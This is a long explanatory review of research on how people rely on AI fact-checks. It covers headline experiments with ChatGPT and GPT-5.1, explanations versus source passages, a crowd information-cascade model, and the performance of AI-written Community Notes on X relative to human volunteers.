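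## What readers do when the AI is wrong

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. For example, a reader over-relies on the AI by believing it when it wrongly says the hospital clip comes from London. The opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, means ignoring correct advice, for example when the AI traces the clip to Kuwait but the reader still believes the caption.

A remedy for over-reliance improves reliance when readers reject more of the AI's wrong answers but still accept the right ones. Following fewer wrong answers isn't enough, since readers could do that by ignoring the AI altogether. If they also reject as many more right answers, the remedy has reduced their reliance without improving it, just as a label can make readers doubt everything without improving their discernment.

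### An AI that could not confirm true news

The best-known experiment on AI fact-checks and readers tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model so old that most of the results are now out of date. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw human fact-checks, some also saw ChatGPT's checks, and some could click a button to see ChatGPT's checks.

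ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Seeing these checks did not improve readers' discernment. It fell by 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

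Readers' belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points. Their belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, perhaps because they took "unsure" to mean that the story might well be true. But this increase was measured on only two headlines, and a different pair could have given a different result.

ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 13 of 20 true stories, which makes it a poor guide to current systems. It had no web search, so it could recognise many false stories as implausible but could not check whether a recent event had happened. It typically replied to a true headline that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. A current chatbot can look the story up. The comparison with human fact-checks is also weak evidence about whether readers prefer people to machines, because ChatGPT hardly ever gave readers a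 reason to believe a true headline.

When the checks were optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened an average of seven or eight of the 40. People who opened a check were more likely to believe a false headline, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled it false. But they chose which checks to open, and may have been more curious about headlines they already found believable.

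### The same reaction to a newer model

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a similar test using GPT-5.1 with web search. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each with a chatbot, and rated it again. One version of the chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones, and both also cited fact-checking sites where possible. Both versions correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of the true headlines, compared with 15% for ChatGPT 3.5.

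| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | -0.96 | -1.02 |
| False | "False" | -0.78 | -0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong AI verdict lowered readers' trust about as much as a correct one raised it. Readers were harder to persuade that a false headline was true, even though their trust in false headlines started lower and so had more room to rise.

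These figures help explain why the newer AI was useful and the older one wasn't. If a wrong verdict on a true headline does about as much harm as a right one does good, the AI helps on average once it is right more often than wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed three true headlines and rejected four, while GPT-5.1 got the great majority right. The 2024 finding that AI checks don't improve readers' judgment therefore looks out of date, but the finding that readers follow wrong verdicts still holds.

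The effect of abstaining is less clear. When the chatbot answered "unverifiable", trust in false headlines fell in both studies, the opposite of what happened with ChatGPT's two "unsure" answers. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in the first study but rose by 0.19 in the second. An AI that declines to judge a post can evidently still change what people think of it, and a platform would have to test its own wording to find out how.

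The study by He and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some people may have changed their ratings just because they reconsidered. But reconsidering alone would not explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

### Explanations compared with source passages

The experiments with headlines compared an AI's verdict with no AI, but a platform choosing between verdicts and signals needs to compare a verdict with the evidence behind it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with 80 people and, again, GPT-3.5. Each person judged 20 Wikipedia-based claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. Another saw a paragraph with the AI's verdict and reasons, based on the same passages.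 The AI's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Source passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Source passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), but they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim.

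Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of claims it gets right, explanations give higher average accuracy when

87p + 35(1 − p) > 79p + 54(1 − p)

which simplifies to 8p > 19(1 − p), or p above about 70%. At 95%, people would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. Many current chatbots are comfortably above 70% on written claims, though less clearly so on pictures from a war.

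The rates in the table might not hold for a better AI, because its errors could be harder to spot. When people rejected one of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, the AI labelled as false a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that supported the claim. A stronger model contradicts itself less often. Its remaining errors are more likely to be coherent arguments based on a bad source, and readers might catch far fewer than 35% of them.

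Still, this can affect the average only so much. If readers caught none of the AI's errors and the other three rates stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to 54/62, or 87%. Explanations would still do better on average with an AI that was right 90% of the time. The other rates would probably change too, since better search would find better passages, and people reading the sources may also misjudge the claims that a strong AI gets wrong.

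A platform that cares most about not discrediting accurate posts might still prefer passages to verdicts, even well above the break-even point, because people reading passages are less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### When people can open the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess with help from an AI. For each claim, one screen showed the AI's prediction of "true" or "false", its certainty as a percentage, and two source documents that opened with a click. Half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation of the prediction, some saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw neither. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research.

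Readers used 73% of the AI's right predictions and 36% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation didn't significantly change either rate, but it did affect how much they read. They opened all the evidence 83% of the time without an explanation, 57% with an explanation of the verdict, and 55% with one about certainty.

This partly supports showing verdicts. Most people who saw a bare verdict here opened every document, which weakens one argument for leaving verdicts out, that people stop examining the evidence once they have an answer. People read less when the verdict came with an explanation, but they did not accept significantly more wrong predictions, perhaps because these explanations quoted the evidence and pointed readers to the relevant part.

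These participants were not reading as people do on a social platform. They had up to five minutes per claim, were paid to take part, and could always choose more research instead of committing to an answer. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened the evidence between 10% and 28% of the time when it was behind an ordinary link.

Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave people even more to work with through their browser extension, which puts an automatic AI check, a chatbot, the underlying data and a chart-building tool beside an article. Twenty-two people used it on an article about the film industry, in which the researchers had planted three accurate claims, two misleading ones and one that the data could not settle. In 79 cases, a participant gave a verdict on one of these claims and the AI had also given a verdict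 on it.

| Type of claim | Verdicts | AI matched the researchers | Participants matched the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

Most of the errors on misleading claims came from one claim, that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. The article inferred this from dramas having the highest average rating, which was true in the data but didn't support the conclusion. The AI tended to check the figure and accept the claim, and so did many participants. Having the data did little to help them notice the faulty inference.

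The difference between 71% and 76% is only four verdicts. Most participants had also seen the AI's answers before giving their own, so the study can't show how well they would have done alone. They were unusually well prepared, with university degrees and experience with charts. The study does show how unevenly people rely on AI. One participant gave up on the automatic check for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict. Another found the charts too demanding and had to depend on AI tools despite trusting them less.

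### Arguments on both sides

To keep one-sided explanations from persuading people of wrong answers, a platform could have the AI give the case for and against each claim. When Si and colleagues tested this, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims the AI had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the claims it had got right. By the same calculation as before, a one-sided explanation gives higher overall accuracy once the AI is right more than 60% of the time.

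People also had an accidental clue, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the side it had been given. About 27% of their judgments rested on noticing that the two sides agreed. A more capable model could argue plausibly for almost anything, which would remove that clue.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a longer format. They had 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judge claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single copy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

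The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage because it was designed to be right only about half the time. Based on the session counts Rahman and colleagues report, people ended up correct in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, a single adviser would beat a debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Both experiments therefore suggest that presenting arguments on both sides helps protect people from an unreliable AI's mistakes but makes a reliable AI less helpful.

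*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows more clearly whether explanations improve reliance or merely reduce it. Participants received science problems too hard for them to solve, with AI answers that were right half the time. The explanations came in several forms, including the model's *reasoning trace*, the working text it produces before its answer.

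| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw the case for and against, but they accepted more answers of both kinds. The paper nevertheless concludes that only the case for and against really helped people tell the answers apart. With 25 people in each group, several of these gaps could be due to chance. People who saw the case for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, so it is the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more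 harm than rejecting a right one.

Here too, people's opinions of a format were a poor guide to how well it worked. They rated the one-sided case helpful most often (83% of the time), but it led them to accept more wrong answers than any other format.

### Stated uncertainty and warnings

A certainty score can improve reliance only if the AI is right more often when the score is high. Warren and colleagues chose claims on which the AI was wrong just as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. People still used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Relying more on the high-certainty predictions would have helped them if the scores had been accurate.

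Explaining the uncertainty in words did not clearly help either. People who read such explanations used 32% of the wrong predictions, while people who saw no explanation used 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some found the explanations contradictory and confusing.

General warnings that an AI can make mistakes are the easiest remedy to add and probably the weakest. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice an AI's errors and found that such warnings had weak, mixed effects. In one experiment they reviewed, by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. The notice applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which one to doubt.

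Describing where an AI tends to fail looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues, also in the review, found that such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A social platform might add a line under verdicts on war footage saying that the AI often gets the place or date of such clips wrong. Unlike a general warning, this would leave readers free to trust the AI on subjects where it does well.

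### Answering before seeing the AI

Another remedy is to ask people for their own judgment first, so that they have something to compare with the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on people who received AI advice, covering tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to judging the headlines in the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

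People resisted most of the bad advice but also rejected two-thirds of the corrections they needed, so under-reliance was the bigger problem in these tasks. Asking readers to answer first could make this worse if they then defend their answer.

Giving their own answer first doesn't reliably protect readers from a persuasive AI either. Participants in the COVID-19 experiment did this, and when the single adviser then argued against them over three rounds, they switched in 75% of the sessions in which the adviser was right and 51% of those in which it was wrong. They were much more willing to change their minds than the people in Berger and colleagues' data, but only somewhat better at choosing when to do so.

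Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge separately. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In a simulation with the existing data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It did about 10 points better when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong, so it is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. That could suit a platform's own reviewers, but people scrolling through a feed won't wait for a second person to decide.

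### Putting the evidence first

None of these experiments showed people the evidence, let them reach a view, and only then revealed the AI's verdict. The nearest results suggest that access to evidence helps people judge when to follow the AI. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's explanation followed it 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. People who also saw the source passages still followed it 87% of the time when it was right, but only 57% when it was wrong. With 16 people in each group, the improvement was not statistically significant, and adding the passages meant readers took more than a minute and a half longer per claim.

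Sources may help even when few people read them. According to Blanchard and colleagues, citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can also make the system seem more trustworthy than it is. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants trusted an AI's explanation no more than the source documents, but those who saw the explanation had more trust in the AI that had written the answer.

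A platform could go further and leave the verdict out. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) came close to testing this in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, with advice that implied an answer but left people to work it out. They also tried adding a disclaimer and highlighting the words the model was least sure of. According to Palod and colleagues, these changes reduced over-reliance but did not improve people's ability to rely on the AI appropriately. However, the tasks were law school admission questions and numerical estimates. Hiding the answer to a logic puzzle gives people nothing new to check, unlike showing them the Kuwaiti footage.

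## What happens when a whole crowd sees the same AI verdict

Most experiments on over-reliance on AI test people one at a time. On a platform, everyone may see the same AI verdict and can also see how other users reacted to it. When users agree, they may only be repeating the AI's answer.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when the crowd adds anything to the AI's verdict. The model extends the theory of *information cascades*, in which people who can see earlier choices end up copying them and ignoring what they know themselves.

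### How the model works

One after another, users judge a story that is equally likely to be true or false. Each user has a private impression, which is right with probability q. Each also sees all earlier users' judgments and the AI's verdict, which is the same for everyone and right with probability a. Users know q and a and combine the evidence perfectly.

The model measures the strength of each piece of evidence in *log-odds*:

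L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Evidence that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and the weight rises with accuracy. The weights of independent pieces of evidence add up, so a user totals the weights for "true" and for "false" and chooses the side with the larger total.

The first user has only the AI's verdict and a private impression. If a is at least q, then L(a) is at least L(q), so the first user repeats the AI's verdict whatever their own impression (the model breaks ties in the AI's favor). The second user knows this, learns nothing from the first judgment, and faces the same choice, as does everyone after them. When a ≥ q, a condition that Lu and colleagues call the Gateway, the public judgments therefore reveal nothing about any user's private impression.

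### An AI that nobody overrules

Suppose q is 0.65 and a is 0.80. A private impression then has a weight of 0.62 and the AI's verdict has a weight of 1.39, more than two private impressions together (1.24). Every user follows the AI, so the crowd is wrong about the same 20% of stories as the AI.

If the AI wrongly accepts the London caption on the hospital clip and 1,000 users judge it, about 650 will privately suspect that the caption is false, but all 1,000 will publicly call it true. Three contrary impressions would be enough to outweigh the AI, but no user learns that others have doubts too.

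The agreement also looks much more convincing than it is. Someone who mistook ten of these judgments for independent opinions would put the odds that they were right at about 490 to 1. The correct odds are 4 to 1, because the only evidence behind them is the AI's verdict. A platform would make this mistake if it counted users' reactions to a labelled post as confirmation of the label.

### An AI that early users can overrule

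If a is only 0.60, the AI's verdict has a weight of 0.41. If the first user's impression agrees with the AI, the public evidence rises to 1.02 in the AI's favour. No single impression can outweigh that, so everyone else follows the AI. If the first user disagrees, their impression outweighs the verdict by 0.21, so they contradict the AI. A second user who also disagrees brings the total against the AI to 0.83, and everyone else rejects its verdict. If the second user agrees with the AI instead, the evidence returns to 0.41 in the AI's favour.

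Let p be the chance that a user's impression agrees with the AI, and u the chance that the crowd ends up on the AI's side. The crowd gets there if the first user agrees, or if the first disagrees, the second agrees, and the process then starts again:

u = p + (1 − p) × p × u

which gives u = p / (1 − p + p²). When the AI is right, p is 0.65 and the crowd ends up right 84% of the time. When the AI is wrong, p is 0.35, and the crowd sides with it 45% of the time and corrects it the other 55%.

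| | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd right when the AI is right | 84% | 100% |
| Crowd right when the AI is wrong | 55% | 0% |
| Crowd right overall | 72% | 80% |

The better AI gives the better overall result here, but its mistakes are permanent. A small improvement in the AI can also make the crowd less accurate. When the AI's accuracy rises from 64% to 66%, everyone follows it, and the crowd's accuracy falls from about 74% to 66%.

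What users do depends on how accurate they think the AI is. If the AI is right 80% of the time and users treated its verdict as weak evidence, the crowd would be right 78% of the time, slightly less often than if they followed the AI. But if accepting a wrong verdict is four times as bad as overturning a right one, following the AI is better only when it is right more than 93% of the time.

Even a crowd that can overrule the AI uses very little of what its members know. In the 60% example, an average of only about two private impressions enter the record before everyone starts copying.

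### How real people weighed the AI

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an experiment Lu and others published in 2022. In each of 480 groups, 11 people judged a news story in turn. Each person gave a first opinion, saw the earlier participants' judgments, and then gave a final opinion. A third of the groups saw no AI verdict, a third saw one before giving their first opinions, and a third saw one afterwards.

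The AI was right about 75% of the stories, while people's own impressions were right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Ideal reasoners would have given the AI about 18 times the weight of their own impression and followed it every time. But all 11 people agreed with the AI in only 4% of the groups that saw its verdict first and 12% of those that saw it later.

The average participant gave the AI about half the weight of their own impression. But they gave it as much weight as three or four earlier participants when they saw its verdict after forming an opinion, and about six when they saw it before forming one. About 20% were classified as giving the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, which in the model means following it at once. Another 46% relied mainly on themselves, and the rest were hard to classify.

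The AI still moved whole groups toward its verdict. Without it, the majority was right about 54% of the time. With it, the majority was right in 71% of groups when the AI was right, but in only 33% to 38% when the AI was wrong. Overall, the AI raised the majority's accuracy to a little over 60%, so these groups would have done better to follow it.

### Giving different users different AIs

One remedy is to show each user a verdict from a different AI, so that one mistake can't mislead everyone. Lu and colleagues simulated this with 60 users whose own impressions were right 70% of the time, some of whom trusted the AI too much and others too little. When each AI was right 85% of the time, separate verdicts raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 88% when each AI was right 60% of the time.

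The simulation assumes that the AIs make mistakes independently, but real ones often don't. In Full Fact's trial, models from three companies accepted the same fake picture of a broken aircraft window. A platform with independent AIs could also combine their answers before showing them to anyone. The majority verdict of five independent AIs, each right 80% of the time, would be right 94% of the time. Much of the benefit in the simulation probably comes from using more AIs rather than from showing different people verdicts from different AIs.

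Another remedy is to call in an expert when a crowd is slow to agree, since agreement takes longer when the AI is wrong. But the difference is small. In the 60% example, the crowd settles after an average of 2.1 judgments when the AI is wrong and 1.7 when it is right. The difference disappears when users trust the AI too much, because they agree immediately. In the simulation of the mixed crowd with the stronger AI, slow agreement triggered a review in only 13% of groups.

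Adding the AI's verdict later doesn't solve the problem either. If 30 of 50 users have already agreed on an answer when a strong AI contradicts it, the last 20 will follow the AI, but the first 30 will still outvote them.

A platform could instead ask some users for their opinion before they see the AI's verdict or anyone else's answer, and count only those opinions. This works if people know something about the subject. If their impressions are right only 51.5% of the time, as in the experiment, a majority of 11 independent people is right 54% of the time.

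### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every story is either true or false and that people's impressions are independent. The experiment contradicts the second assumption. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the story, and about a third of groups turned against the AI whether or not it was right. People evidently share some misconceptions, so a real crowd would be worse at correcting certain mistakes than the model predicts.

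The model also gives everyone the same q, but someone who has worked in the Kuwaiti hospital might be 99% sure where the clip comes from. Their judgment would have a weight of 4.6, which easily outweighs an AI that is right 80% of the time. The model leaves out explanations and sources too.

It fits a label that everyone sees better than it fits Grok's current replies, most of which reach only a few dozen people.

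### Whether Grok replaces volunteers

In the model, people keep judging posts even when their judgments add no information. On X, a chatbot that answers in a minute might also lead people to stop checking posts.

Volunteers proposed fewer Community Notes after Grok's account launched in early March 2025. Zhou and Hou (2026), in *From Notes to Bots*, used the three months before the launch to project Community Notes activity without it. The news site Indicator reports that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection over the next three months. *@Grok Is This True?* also describes a substantial fall in proposed notes and speculates that chatbots may be replacing them, but says it "does not provide evidence of a causal effect".

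That caution is justified, because the programme was already weakening. An earlier Indicator article reports that the share of notes X published peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. Volunteers were also leaving sooner. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that 46% of volunteers who started in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, compared with 40% of those who started in the second half. Both follow-up periods ended before Grok's launch.

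Some note writers may have given up because X rarely published their notes. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold with those whose first note fell just below it. Publication seemed to make a second note 9.6 percentage points more likely, but the effect could plausibly be anything from a 3.3-point fall to a 23.5-point rise, so this explanation is unproven too.

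A projection can account for a steady decline but not for one-off events, and three months is a short period from which to estimate a decline. In May 2025, within Zhou and Hou's three months, a fault briefly made notes invisible on X, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. The United States also changed presidents in the months before the launch, which may have led people to write more notes than usual.

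A comparison group is the best protection against such coincidences, but Grok's account became available across X at once. The choice of comparison can also change the answer. An earlier study found that posts in Reddit's advice communities fell by 8.3% after ChatGPT's launch. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities whose questions a chatbot could answer with control communities, and its results rule out any fall larger than 3.4%.

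To see whether Grok and volunteers deal with the same posts, Bobek and colleagues matched 69,157 posts on which users had called Grok, for any purpose, with X's data on notes. Users had requested a note on 11.2% of the posts, and volunteers had written one on 4.9%. Where a note became public, someone had called Grok first in 85.7% of cases. Yet after accounting for a post's popularity, topic and other features, the number of Grok calls did not predict whether the post would get a note request or a public note.

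If Grok's answers discouraged volunteers, posts with more answers might get fewer notes. But those posts are probably also more doubtful, and so more likely to need a note, and the two effects could cancel out. A comparison between posts would also miss the effect of volunteers giving up entirely, because a volunteer who quits stops writing notes on every post, including those where nobody calls Grok. Bobek and colleagues say they can't determine whether Grok affects note-writing.

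In early 2026, volunteers were still writing notes on some of the posts that users asked Grok to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% of the posts had no note of any kind, though many were accurate and didn't need correcting. When volunteers did write notes, the first one came before the first recorded request to Grok 45.5% of the time. The true share is probably lower, because the sample contained only a tenth of the requests and would often have missed the earliest. Still, the median note came half an hour after the first recorded request, so many volunteers and Grok users seem to have reacted to the same posts at about the same time.

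Grok may well have replaced some human checking, but nobody has shown how much. X could find out by switching off Grok's fact-checking replies for a random selection of topics or countries and comparing how many notes people wrote there and elsewhere. The counts would need to exclude notes by AI note writers.

X has its own reason to want the answer, because Grok uses volunteers' notes, as it did with the fake airport video. If people stop writing notes because Grok answers faster, Grok will have fewer notes to correct its mistakes with.

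## Whether human approval works when AI writes the notes

Raters like AI-written Community Notes at least as much as human-written ones. But approval takes hours, and most notes are never approved. There is also little evidence that raters check whether a note is true.

### How raters score AI notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether a post needed a note and to write one if so. Li and Bakker compared the 1,614 notes it proposed with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from people they grouped by viewpoint.

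| Raters' viewpoint | "Helpful" ratings per AI note | "Helpful" ratings per human note |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better with all three groups, even though X marks them as AI-written on the rating form. But the table probably overstates the difference in quality. Only 814 of the 1,597 posts had notes of both kinds, and people may have had a reason not to write notes on the others. When Li and Bakker allowed for differences between posts, the AI's advantage among centrist raters fell from 0.104 to 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

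Despite the better ratings, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. The median AI note got 22 ratings, and the median human note got 51.

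Under X's scoring formula, a note with 22 ratings needs a mean residual of 0.56 to reach a score of 0.40, while a note with 51 ratings needs 0.47. When AI and human notes were written within an hour of each other, their success rates were almost the same, at 21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human notes. The comparison includes only 190 AI notes, but it suggests that timing explains most of AI notes' lower success rate.

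### Why other comparisons disagree

The R Street Institute found nearly the opposite when it examined every note from September 2025 to March 2026. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, and these AI notes reached Helpful status about twice as often as human notes.

| Comparison | AI notes that reached Helpful status | Human notes that did |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, notes on the posts their AI chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
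| Li and Bakker, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| R Street Institute, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all notes from February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Human-written notes succeeded twice as often on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI chose as they did across X. Much of the AI's lead in the wider comparisons therefore probably comes from which posts it writes about. X sends AI writers posts that users already doubt, while people also write notes on posts that few others see or care about.

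People also write notes defending posts as not misleading, and X doesn't display those notes. They made up about 17.6% of the human notes in R Street's data, and without them the human success rate would be about 10.8%. That still leaves a large gap, but the gap doesn't measure who writes the better note on a given post.

How AI notes compare with human notes also depends on which people are in the comparison. *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (Gong and Wu, 2026) found that AI notes trailed those of expert contributors. AI notes can still beat the average, because the average includes many people who write badly or seldom. Li and Bakker's AI had a higher success rate than 78.4% of the people who had written at least 30 notes, so roughly a fifth of these regular writers did better.

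In an early ranking from Indicator, the leading AI writer had 174 Helpful notes out of 1,143, or 15%. Five of the nine people listed below it had a higher success rate, and one had succeeded with 53 of 69 notes. The ranking was by number of Helpful notes, so it left out less successful people, but it shows that the AI led because it wrote so many notes.

X's own AI writer may since have caught up with the experts. In June 2026, Miller and colleagues compared it with X's "top writers", who made up only 3.5% of active human writers. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, the AI's were more likely to reach Helpful status. But a person needs a lifetime hit rate of only 4% and ten more successes than failures to become a top writer, which is a low bar for an expert. Miller and colleagues also work on the AI they evaluated.

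AI writers are worst at deciding whether a post needs a note. Raters who marked an AI note "not helpful" said it wasn't needed 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note in R Street's data correctly said a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had said there. Other AI notes fact-checked jokes. Over seven months, raters marked AI notes as not needed 277,282 times. If each rating took 90 seconds, as the institute assumes, these took volunteers about 6,900 hours.

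The AI's advantage also varies by subject. Li and Bakker's AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Yet AI writers flagged manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% of notes by people. Li and Bakker's results give little support for R Street's explanation that AI has a natural advantage in detecting altered pictures.

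### More notes, but still hours of waiting

In June 2026, X's AI writer was first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer proposed one. The median post was about three hours old when it reached the AI writer's largest feed, and a tenth of posts arrived within nine minutes of being published.

Raters then have to approve the note, which takes about as long for AI notes as for human ones. R Street found a median of 6.0 hours from writing to a first verdict for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, though both fell to around five hours by early 2026. A typical successful AI note will therefore appear perhaps eight or nine hours after the post, early enough to prevent some of the reposts. Writing the notes instantly would remove only part of this delay.

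The gain in the number of notes is clearer. Miller and colleagues report that the number reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before AI began writing notes, and September 2026. Among posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, often on fast-moving events or subjects that require cultural knowledge.

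Some of the posts in the 42% might have had a note even without AI. Miller and colleagues point out that people may have seen a good AI note and decided not to write their own.

A rough calculation suggests that fewer human-written notes now reach the public than before AI writers arrived. X now publishes 186 notes a day for every 100 it published daily before then. If its own AI writer still accounts for 52% of them, as it did in June, the other 89 come from people and other AI writers. The number of published human-written notes would then have fallen by at least 11%. The overall increase is still large, and AI writers may not have caused the fall, because the number of volunteers was already shrinking. R Street found no clear decline in the number of notes people proposed up to March 2026.

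Publishing more notes would help little if it exhausted the raters. X's AI writer used only 22% of ratings in June. Per rating, it produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes as all other writers combined. This efficiency comes partly from good drafts and partly from withdrawing poorly rated notes before many people have rated them.

### Drafts that people can improve

In Collaborative Notes, Grok revises its draft after raters suggest changes, which should combine the strengths of AI and people. De and colleagues found that raters scored the later versions higher. Notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three, although the scores often fell before rising again.

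Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status. Each version counts as a separate note, which lowers the figure, but posts averaged fewer than two versions. Counting by post could raise the figure to at most 3.3%, far below the rates for ordinary AI and human notes.

The main problem seems to be too few raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, half the number a note generally needs, even after De and colleagues combined all of its versions. The median was 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 40.9% of people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so an improved note had to win approval from mostly new raters.

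The raters who took part were unusually committed and had more polarised viewpoints than other raters. More than 83% had already earned the right to write notes. Suggestions from the most active raters led to larger improvements, while those from people with extreme viewpoints led to smaller ones. In about 5% of all suggestions, raters objected to the use of AI in Community Notes.

Still, 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note. These may be harder posts, which would make a low success rate less surprising. Since revision improves the notes, getting more people to rate them would probably help more than improving the drafting.

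### Notes that never appear

Most notes are neither approved nor rejected. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for more ratings. Some had support from only one side, but 7,040 AI notes had too few ratings. R Street projects that 6,193 of these would reach Helpful status if enough people rated them.

That projection is too optimistic because it assumes that neglected notes would succeed as often as those that got a verdict, about 88% of the time. People may well have ignored many of the neglected notes because the posts didn't need correcting. Laprevotte is more cautious, estimating that of 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every main check except the score threshold, about a third would also reach the threshold if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44.3% got no more ratings from established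 raters after their first day.

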